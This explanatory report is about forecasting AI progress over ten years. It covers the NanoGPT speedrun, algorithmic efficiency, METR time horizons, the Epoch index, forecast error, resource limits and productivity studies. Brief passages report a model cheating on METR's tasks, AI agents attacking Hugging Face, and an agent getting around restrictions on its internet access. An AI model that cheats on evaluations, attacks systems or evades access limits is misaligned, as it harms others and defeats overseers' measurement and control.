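The largest step, 47%, combined four changes to the model. A 43% step came mostly from adopting newly released software. The smallest step, 2%, came from training on smaller batches of text. Many records combined several changes, so the typical change was smaller than the typical step.

Later gains were smaller. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 people up to March 2026, when the record time was 1.43 minutes. The contest had tightened its timing rules after the 21st record, which took 3.00 minutes under the new rules. The next 56 records together made training 2.1 times faster, an average gain of about 1.3% each. A forecaster who extended the pace of the first eight months would have predicted a time of about two seconds for March 2026, far below the actual 86 seconds.

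METR's classification of the records helps explain the slowdown. The first 20 mostly brought in techniques that researchers had already published, while later entrants had to invent more of their own. Even so, of the 31-fold speedup in training, the changes that METR rates as shallow or moderate account for a factor of 21, and the deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

By the contest's second year, even small gains took a lot of work. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025, with rough savings of between half a second and four seconds each. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how a group of Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments before they cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, in May 2026. A post by Wang (2026) reports a record of 77.34 seconds in June, 35 times faster than at the start of the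 contest.

METR also estimates that making training 1% faster takes people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that fail, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 70 such gains and 1,100 hours.

The contest is a limited guide to the whole field. Its log leaves out failed ideas, and Jordan concedes that some of the methods are unlikely to work on larger models. But the methods of October 2024, which had made the small model about 3.5 times faster to train, still cut the cost of training by a factor of 2.5 when he applied them to a model twelve times larger.

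### Are most innovations small?

The speedrun's many modest steps fit Hanson's view that small improvements provide most of the value of innovation, though he allows for exceptions such as nuclear weapons. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps in performance make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He adds that a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it works well, which spreads out its effect.

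Hanson's critics pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and surpassed its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are. Two such leaps in a row would be better evidence. He also proposed a test. If AI research depended unusually heavily on a few breakthroughs, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. Citations follow almost the same distribution in most academic fields, and he expected the same in AI. The test is fairly weak, as he partly admits, because citations might reflect how a paper ranks within its field rather than how much it achieved.

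One of his readers raised a different problem, which is that small steps in research can still produce a sudden change in what a technology does. The first atomic bomb, for example, needed many small improvements, and its yield was zero until the last of them was in place.

The first twenty steps of the speedrun made training fifteen times faster in eight months. By contrast, Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, partly because he saw no sign of unusually large leaps.

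Gundlach and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against Hanson's view. They tried to explain Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They first took a small modern model, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the combined gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

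They then trained models of several sizes. The older design was the LSTM, which researchers commonly used for language until the transformer, the basis of today's language models, appeared in 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. As Ho reads their results, it was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at thirty times that amount. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023 and could account for a gain of 3,360 times:

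- 352 times from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer;
- 3.7 times from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from;
- about 2.6 times from everything else they included.

The first two changes, whose benefit grows with scale, make up 88% of the explained 3,360-fold gain and would still account for 72% of the full 22,000-fold gain. Both shares are calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply.

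The result depends on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with fewer than 10¹⁷ operations and projected the trend to runs about 100,000 times larger. When they varied the gap between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the explained gain. Their study stops in 2023 and leaves out most gains from post-training.

Their finding does not completely refute Hanson. Developers needed a big idea to gain so much from scale, but they also needed many smaller ones to train a transformer at the scale of 2023. These included better chips, software to spread the work across thousands of them, and ways to keep long training runs stable. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that measures of efficiency miss many such improvements.

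### Smooth and uneven decades

The size of individual advances affects how far a forecaster should trust a trend. *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress* explains that many small discoveries tend to produce a steady trend because differences in how many arrive each year mostly average out.

If the forecaster expects 50 improvements of about 15% each, the actual number will usually be close to 50, and there is about a 70% chance that efficiency will improve by a factor of between 380 and 2,600. If the forecaster instead expects two improvements of about 32 times each, there is a 14% chance that neither arrives and efficiency does not improve, and a 32% chance that three or more arrive and improve it by a factor of over 30,000. The two forecasts have about the same expected number of doublings, but the second should have a much wider range.

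A large idea can also produce a smooth trend if its benefit grows with scale. The transformer was a single design change, but developers gained more from it each time they trained a larger model. Because compute grew fairly steadily, efficiency seemed to grow steadily too, as if researchers were making an equally useful discovery every year. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well. A forecaster who expects growth in compute to halve would need to reconsider the efficiency trend too. Ho thinks the link may be looser, since AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

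The smooth trend in measured efficiency can continue even after new ideas have stopped. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers using the same improved transformer every year while their compute keeps growing. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

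## Extending the trend for ten years

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) calculate that effective compute could grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade if better chips, higher spending and better algorithms together keep multiplying it by ten every year. But this growth could produce anything from steady to exponential growth in what AI can do, and they don't claim to know which. A forecaster who wants to predict AI's abilities in 2036 would do better to extend a measure of ability. The two most quoted measures are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

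### METR's time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the formula that METR (2026) uses, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

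*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the system has an even chance on a 12-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of about 70 minutes. Those values roughly describe Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works alone. AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster. The system also can't necessarily do half of all 12-hour jobs, because most of METR's tasks involve software, and they come with complete instructions and results that a computer can check. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer.

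The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. After that, METR began to run out of hard tasks. None of its roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. METR also tried some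 tasks that depend on judgement, asking models to design new tests of AI. Its staff found none of the tests useful.

All these figures are much less precise than they look. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been noise. The human times are uncertain too. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR did time were few and unrepresentative.

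The curve can give a strictly better model a shorter horizon. METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the estimate for long tasks.

How cheating is scored can change the estimated horizon more than any of the factors above. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of the three reliable.

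### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark, or standard test, covers only a narrow range of ability. Strong models all get nearly full marks on an easy one, and weak models all score close to zero on a hard one. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets an ability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

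1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests.

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167, and the best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. The scale has no natural zero, so Astra is not a third more capable than GPT-4, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Unlike degrees, the points may not all represent the same amount of improvement. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal units, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" have no sound basis. The index also misses any ability that nobody has written a test for, and developers have good reason to train their models for the existing tests.

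Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's own figure for the period since 2023. This is weak confirmation because the rule comes from the same models.

### Three doubling times

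In January 2026, METR (2026) published three doubling times for the 50% horizon: 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 if it starts in 2023 and 89 if it starts in 2024. The table extends each trend for ten years from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and treats a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 10 years | Horizon after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 390,000 times | 2,400 working years |
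| 131 days | 6.9 times | 250 million times | 1.5 million working years |
| 89 days | 17 times | 2.6 trillion times | 15 billion working years |

The last figure is longer than the age of the universe. The rows differ by a factor of more than six million only because their trend lines start in different years.

The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, compared with 131 days for the newer set. Both calculations used mostly the same models. Over ten years, switching to the newer set makes the forecast 57 times larger.

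Even the smallest figure in the table makes little sense as a length of task. METR counts something as a long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task. A 2,400-year task would have to be a single piece of work that no person could live to finish, so there would be no human time to compare the AI with. People do complete projects that take thousands of years of combined work, but only by dividing the work and correcting each other. METR's tasks involve no collaboration, so it calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught".

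The early part of the extrapolation is easier to interpret. On the slowest trend, a 12-hour horizon reaches a working month in about two years, a working year in four and a 40-year career in just under seven. If a trend like this continued, AI would, well before 2036, be able to do almost any software task that a person could specify and a computer could check. After that, the time horizon would no longer be a useful measure of progress.

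Genewein and colleagues also make a ten-year projection that avoids the problem by keeping the work the same and projecting only its price. The projection could be wrong, but its meaning is clear. If the cost of computing a given result falls fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

Horizons should arguably grow even faster than exponentially. A system that could do everything people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. METR finds the argument reasonable but warns that there is little data on how much the growth would speed up. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing only the assumption about this speedup moves the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

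Naam thinks the starting point is wrong as well. He calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google from data the companies released about their own staff's use of AI. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. A fixed gap of that size would matter little over ten years, because 33-fold growth takes about five doublings, or less than three years on the slowest trend. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap is widening, but if he is right, the slower growth would affect the horizon in 2036 far more than the lower starting point would.

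### Five thousand times more capable

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend METR's 80% time horizon to 2030, using a doubling time of seven months. They conclude that AI in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

The arithmetic is correct. A 5,000-fold increase takes a little over 12 doublings, or about seven years, which is the time from GPT-4's release to 2030. The mistake is to call the result a 5,000-fold increase in capability. Someone who can run a marathon can run about 420 times as far as someone who can run only 100 metres, but that doesn't make them 420 times as fit.

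The Epoch index gives a very different ratio for the same progress. By Naam's rule of thumb, 12 doublings of the horizon correspond to about 60 points, which would raise GPT-4's score from 126 to about 187, an increase of 49%. Neither 49% nor 5,000-fold measures how much more capable AI would be.

O'Neill and colleagues warn that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. They could have kept their forecast and avoided the problem by saying that AI in 2030 will have a 50% or 80% chance of completing tasks of a certain length.

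### How the error grows

In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), the researchers Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how quickly such forecasts become unreliable. They assume that a technology improves at a steady underlying rate, and that a random shock makes each year somewhat better or worse than the rate alone would. If the shocks have variance *σ*² on a logarithmic scale, a forecast made from *m* years of data for *τ* years ahead has an error variance of about

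*σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term comes from future shocks, one for each year of the forecast. The second comes from having to estimate the underlying rate from *m* years of data, because any error in that estimate repeats every year.

METR's trend covers about six years, from 2019 to 2025. With *m* = 6, the variance is 1.2*σ*² for a one-year forecast and 26.7*σ*² for a ten-year forecast. The typical error, the square root of the variance, is therefore nearly five times larger at ten years. Most of the ten-year variance comes from the second term, which contributes 16.7*σ*².

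Suppose that a typical shock makes one year's growth too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. A 95% range for the ten-year forecast would then extend by a factor of about 66 in each direction. On the slowest trend, the range for the horizon in ten years would be 36 to 156,000 working years.

A forecaster who thinks progress has sped up might prefer the trend since 2024, but that leaves only about two years of data. With *m* = 2, the variance at ten years rises to 60*σ*². The formula also assumes that the underlying rate never changes, but a forecaster who starts the trend in 2024 doubts this. The true uncertainty is larger than the formula implies and includes the possibility that growth stops.

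### Exponentials and S-curves

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. The table compares the two for a horizon that starts at 12 hours and doubles every 196 days. The S-curve has an invented limit of 2,000 hours, or one working year.

| Years ahead | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 hours | 43 hours |
| 2 | 158 hours | 147 hours |
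| 3 | 573 hours | 447 hours |
| 4 | 2,080 hours | 1,020 hours |
| 5 | 7,530 hours | 1,580 hours |
| 10 | 4.7 million hours | 2,000 hours |

After three years, the curves differ by 22%. METR's measurements have usually been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so nobody could tell the curves apart until the fourth year, when the S-curve would already have reached half its limit. If growth followed the S-curve, the exponential forecast would be more than 2,000 times too high by the tenth year.

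METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that if you fit an S-curve using only data from its early part, tiny changes in the data move the estimated limit enormously. This instability is a good reason not to publish an S-curve, but it isn't evidence that the trend won't level off.

Several S-curves in a row can also look like a single exponential. Suppose that one method makes a system ten times better over two years and then yields no further gains, but a new method arrives every two years and does the same. After ten years the system is 100,000 times better, and its progress forms a fairly straight line on a logarithmic chart. If no fourth method arrives, progress stops after six years at 1,000 times, and a forecaster could not have predicted this from the first six years of the chart. Computers advanced through such a series of methods, from relays to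 vacuum tubes to transistors. In AI, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes how a new kind of training produced reasoning models, which made breakthroughs on several benchmarks. A forecaster who extends the line for ten years is assuming that more such methods will arrive on time.

Experts can be badly wrong when they forecast a break from a trend, as they were with solar power. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall during the 2010s. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a fall of 23% and the highest a fall of 46%, while the true fall was about 80%. By 2010, solar panels had been getting steadily cheaper for more than thirty years, so extending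 that trend would have been more accurate than the experts' projections.

The rise in processor clock speeds did not continue. Intel's chips ran at 25 megahertz in 1989 and at 3,800 in 2004, a rise of about 38% a year. Ten more years at that rate would have taken them to about 95,000 megahertz. But faster chips became too hot to cool, and twenty years later the fastest desktop processors ran at only about 6,000. Chips kept improving in other ways, mainly because manufacturers put several processors on each one. Although a 2004 forecast of "better computers" would have been right, extending the clock-speed trend for ten years would have given a figure more than ten times too high.

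Solar power is the more encouraging precedent for continued AI progress, but the price of solar panels took about forty years to fall by a factor of a few hundred. The time horizon grows by the same factor in under five years, even on METR's slowest trend, so it would reach any limit much sooner.

### Chips, money, power and data

Epoch AI examined the likely limits in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, and found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. On current trends, the largest models that year would use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025. The data centres to train them would cost about $200 billion and need gigawatts of power, and AI as a whole would use roughly 1–2% of the world's electricity. AI companies' revenue has been tripling every year, which would help pay for this growth.

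Epoch AI expects AI to solve many of today's hard benchmarks by 2030, but it doesn't claim to know when AI will match people at everything. Some tasks show no progress yet, so they have no trend to extend.

Its figures look much less comfortable if they have to last until 2036:

- **Chips.** Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, while the total capacity of the world's leading AI chips grows only 2.3-fold. This is possible because one large training run occupies only about 2.5% of that capacity. At these rates, a single run would need all of it after five to seven years. Longer runs would postpone the problem a little, but after that, training could grow no faster than the supply of chips.
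- **Money.** Genewein and colleagues put the growth of spending on AI hardware at 2.5-fold a year. If the $200 billion for 2030 grew at that rate for another five years, it would come to nearly $20 trillion, or about two-thirds of the current annual output of the United States.
- **Power.** AI's use of electricity grows about 1.6-fold a year. If it reached 1.2% of world demand in 2030, five more years would take it to about 12.6% of that demand.
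- **Data.** Training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, and good human writing is becoming scarce. Epoch AI expects developers to make up the difference with images, video and text that AI systems generate themselves. Of the four limits, this one is the hardest to put a date on.

AI could still keep improving after the early 2030s. Better algorithms could become the main source of progress, and AI could enlarge the economy enough to pay for more hardware. But at least two of the causes of past growth probably can't continue, so a forecaster can't extend the trend to 2036 by assuming that the same causes will keep driving it.

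The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel of experts, considers four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its present pace or accelerates. Evidence from late 2026 counts against a stall so far. If horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, they are growing about tenfold a year, faster than the trend of doubling every 131 days. There is much less evidence on tasks that depend on judgement, which METR has only just begun to measure.

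Companies and governments could also choose to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training that involved tool use for its most capable models.

Pauses this short hardly affect a ten-year forecast. Two weeks without progress would leave the horizon about 5% lower on the slowest trend and 10% lower on the fastest. If only one company stops, the best model in the world may not be delayed at all. A two-year worldwide halt would reduce the slowest trend's ten-year growth from 390,000-fold to 30,000-fold, but the horizon would still reach about 180 working years, far beyond any task that METR could set. A lasting change in the growth rate would make a much bigger difference.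 If the doubling time rose from 196 days to two years, the horizon would grow only 32-fold in a decade, to a little over two working months.

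## From better steps to finished work

METR's time horizon has doubled every few months, even though each new AI model often beats the last by only a few percentage points on ordinary tests. This can happen if a long task consists of many steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it, because a small gain in accuracy at each step then makes success much more likely. In other kinds of work, a huge gain at one step makes almost no difference, because the job can't be finished until the other steps are done.

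### When every step must succeed

Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that success at one step has no bearing on the next. The chance that all of them succeed is *p*ⁿ. The number of steps that a system can complete with probability *s* is

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
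| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a system can do. Raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% therefore roughly doubles that length, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds only about 12%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that tests of short tasks therefore make AI progress look slower than it is. Once models score 99%, further gains look tiny, but each halving of the remaining errors still about doubles the length of task they can finish. The formula doesn't show whether developers will be able to keep halving the errors.

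In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Since the model had all the knowledge it needed and didn't have to plan, its failures were in carrying out the instructions.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But among those that answered without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, its chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69. Larger models completed more turns than smaller ones, although most of the smaller ones were just as accurate on a single step.

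Models that reason before they answer did far better. In a version where models had to add up many words in one turn, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If their errors were independent, GPT-5 made one error in about 9,800 steps, Claude one in 1,900 and Gemini one in 540. On a test of single steps, all three would score between 99.8% and 100%, a gap too small to suggest that GPT-5 could total a list eighteen times as long as Gemini could.

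However, adding up numbers is a narrow exercise, and the models date from 2025. Sinha and colleagues consider success on this exercise necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

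2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is its 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls *h* the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why a system with a one-day horizon can't do a two-day task just by working twice.

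The model also predicts that tasks must be much shorter for an agent to complete them reliably. An agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon a seventh and its 99% horizon a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. In a ten-year forecast, that delay could determine whether AI is useful by the end of the period for work where mistakes have serious consequences.

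Ord no longer believes the risk is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data in which, for every model, the risk of failure per minute fell as tasks got longer. If this is right, agents would do better on very long tasks than his half-life predicts, but worse on short ones.

The choice of curve makes a large difference at high reliability. With a 12-hour horizon, Ord's original model gives an agent a 99% chance of success on tasks of about ten minutes. The METR curve that roughly describes Claude Opus 4.6 has the same horizon but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 20 seconds. METR has too little data to choose between such curves, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

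The apparent fall in risk might also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time in half of all tasks and 99.9% of the time in the other half. The average success rate is then 55% for tasks of 20 steps and 49% for tasks of 40. If all tasks were equally hard, a rate of 55% at 20 steps would fall to 30% at 40. The drop in the mixed case is smaller because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by step 20, not because it becomes more reliable as it works.

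Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't distinguish this kind of mixture from a real fall in risk, and proposes using repeated attempts instead. If the risk is constant, an agent should succeed at a one-hour task twice in a row as often as it completes a comparable two-hour task. If the risk falls, it should complete the two-hour task more often than that.

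Zhao found no model in METR's data whose risk clearly fell. In the older of two datasets, Zhao found signs that the risk rose for the five strongest models. In the newer one, those signs disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that lasts longer. Nobody can check this from METR's data, so it remains unclear whether the risk rises or falls.

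### Errors that spread and errors that get fixed

The simple formula fails badly when one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes there were, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did equally well whether the record was right or wrong, so developers may already have learned to fix this weakness.

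But it underestimates systems that can notice and correct their mistakes. If a system makes an error at 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them, its uncorrected error rate is 0.1%, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. It then has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, rather than 69. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports some evidence of this from records of failed attempts. A newer model adapted to its mistakes much better than an old version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat whatever had not worked.

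People may still be better than AI at recovering from early mistakes. They completed about half of METR's 90-minute tasks, so by the half-life formula they should have completed about 0.4% of the 12-hour ones, but they completed over 20%. Ord suggests this is because they recovered from early mistakes, although he notes that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

A system can correct only the errors it detects. In programming, a failed test often reveals them within seconds. A legal strategy or a plan to reorganise a hospital has no such test, so a person has to read and judge it. This review adds time to the job, however fast the AI is.

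### Weak links

Imagine a report that takes ten hours, of which six go on analysis and writing and four on interviews and getting approval. If AI did the analysis and writing instantly, the report would still take four hours. The job would be 2.5 times faster, and no improvement in the AI's writing could make it any faster than that. In general, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *m*, the whole job becomes

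1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*m*)

times faster.

| AI's speed on its share of the work | AI does 60% | AI does 90% | AI does 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 times faster | 2.2 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times faster | 2.5 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| Instant | 2.5 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Once AI does its 60% of the work ten times faster, making it infinitely fast speeds up the whole job by only another 15%. Extending AI's share from 60% to 90% raises the limit on the overall speedup from 2.5 times to 10 times. Each further halving of the remaining share doubles that limit, just as each halving of the error rate doubles the number of steps AI can complete. In both cases, progress can have modest effects for years before a similar amount of further progress has a very large effect.

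The formula assumes that people keep doing the job the same way, but they might drop one of the interviews or let AI approve routine reports. A worker waiting for approval can also start on the next report, which lets the firm produce more even though each report takes as long as before.

### The O-ring argument

Weak links affect quality as well as speed. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model, which multiplies together the quality of every task needed to make a product, so one badly done task spoils the rest. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

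Suppose that a product requires five tasks and a worker does each at 90% of the best possible quality. The product is worth 0.9⁵, or 59% of its potential. If machines do four of the tasks perfectly, its value rises to 90%. The worker's remaining task also becomes more important, because doing it perfectly would now add 10 percentage points instead of about 7.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) describes another gain for the worker, who has more time for the tasks that remain. Someone who divides ten hours equally among ten tasks has one hour for each. If machines take over six, the worker has two and a half hours for each of the other four and can do them better. Partial automation can therefore raise workers' incomes. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts that only add up the tasks AI could do will overstate how many workers it displaces, at least where the quality of each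 task affects the value of the others. Workers lose this benefit if machines can do all of their tasks.

When the qualities of tasks multiply, automating one of them can also lose a firm money, even if the machine is cheap. If a machine did one of the five tasks at 70% quality while the worker did the rest as before, the product's value would fall from 59% to 46% of its potential. A firm might sensibly refuse to use such a machine for years and then adopt it soon after a modest improvement.

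Handing work back and forth can have a similar effect. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model a job as a sequence of steps that AI can carry out in unbroken chains. If AI can do every step of a five-step job except the third, for example, a person has to take over in the middle, understand what the AI has done and hand the work back. Once AI can do the third step, the interruption disappears too, so the gain is larger than the time that step used to take.

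### A company that doubled its pull requests

Software companies have the best data on how much speeding up one step with AI improves the final product. Programmers usually submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. In June 2025, a software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each completed.

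*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The target seems to have had little effect. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to increase with use.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. After removing changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues put the gain at 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave only 1.14 and 1.18, neither clearly distinguishable from no gain. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on how much developers could use it. They found little sign that developers had cheated by splitting their work into smaller pull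 requests, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

The extra code had to go through review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on only about three a month and approved many more without comment. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from 19% to 84%.

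Human review would have been the bottleneck, and the company partly removed this review. This caused no obvious harm, since the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. But hidden defects and hard-to-maintain code can take years to cause trouble, and He and colleagues could not measure either of these or the value of the additional code.

### From code to software that people use

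In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gains at stages closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that finish a line of code to agents that work alone, and the table gives the combined effect of adopting all of them.

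| What they counted | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

A forecaster could report that AI had increased programmers' output by 1,630% or by 30%, depending on which row they chose. He and colleagues found that pull requests doubled, but these come well before a release, so the company may have gained much less in finished software.

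Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production model in which human effort at each stage is a poor substitute for the output of the stage before. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. To see how restrictive that is, take a single stage that gives equal weight to code and human effort. With this elasticity, and *X* times as much code but no more human effort, output is

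(½*X*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

times its original level. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but any fixed weights would produce some such limit.

Counting releases may understate the gain, because one release can contain a single new feature or twenty. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen in any. Either the additional apps were not very good, or people had not found them yet. The data don't show which, and they exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI might have been more useful.

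The early evidence therefore favours the case for small effects, but it covers only tools from 2022 to early 2026. The same weak-link model predicts much larger effects if AI learns to do the later stages well.

### Rising tides and crashing waves

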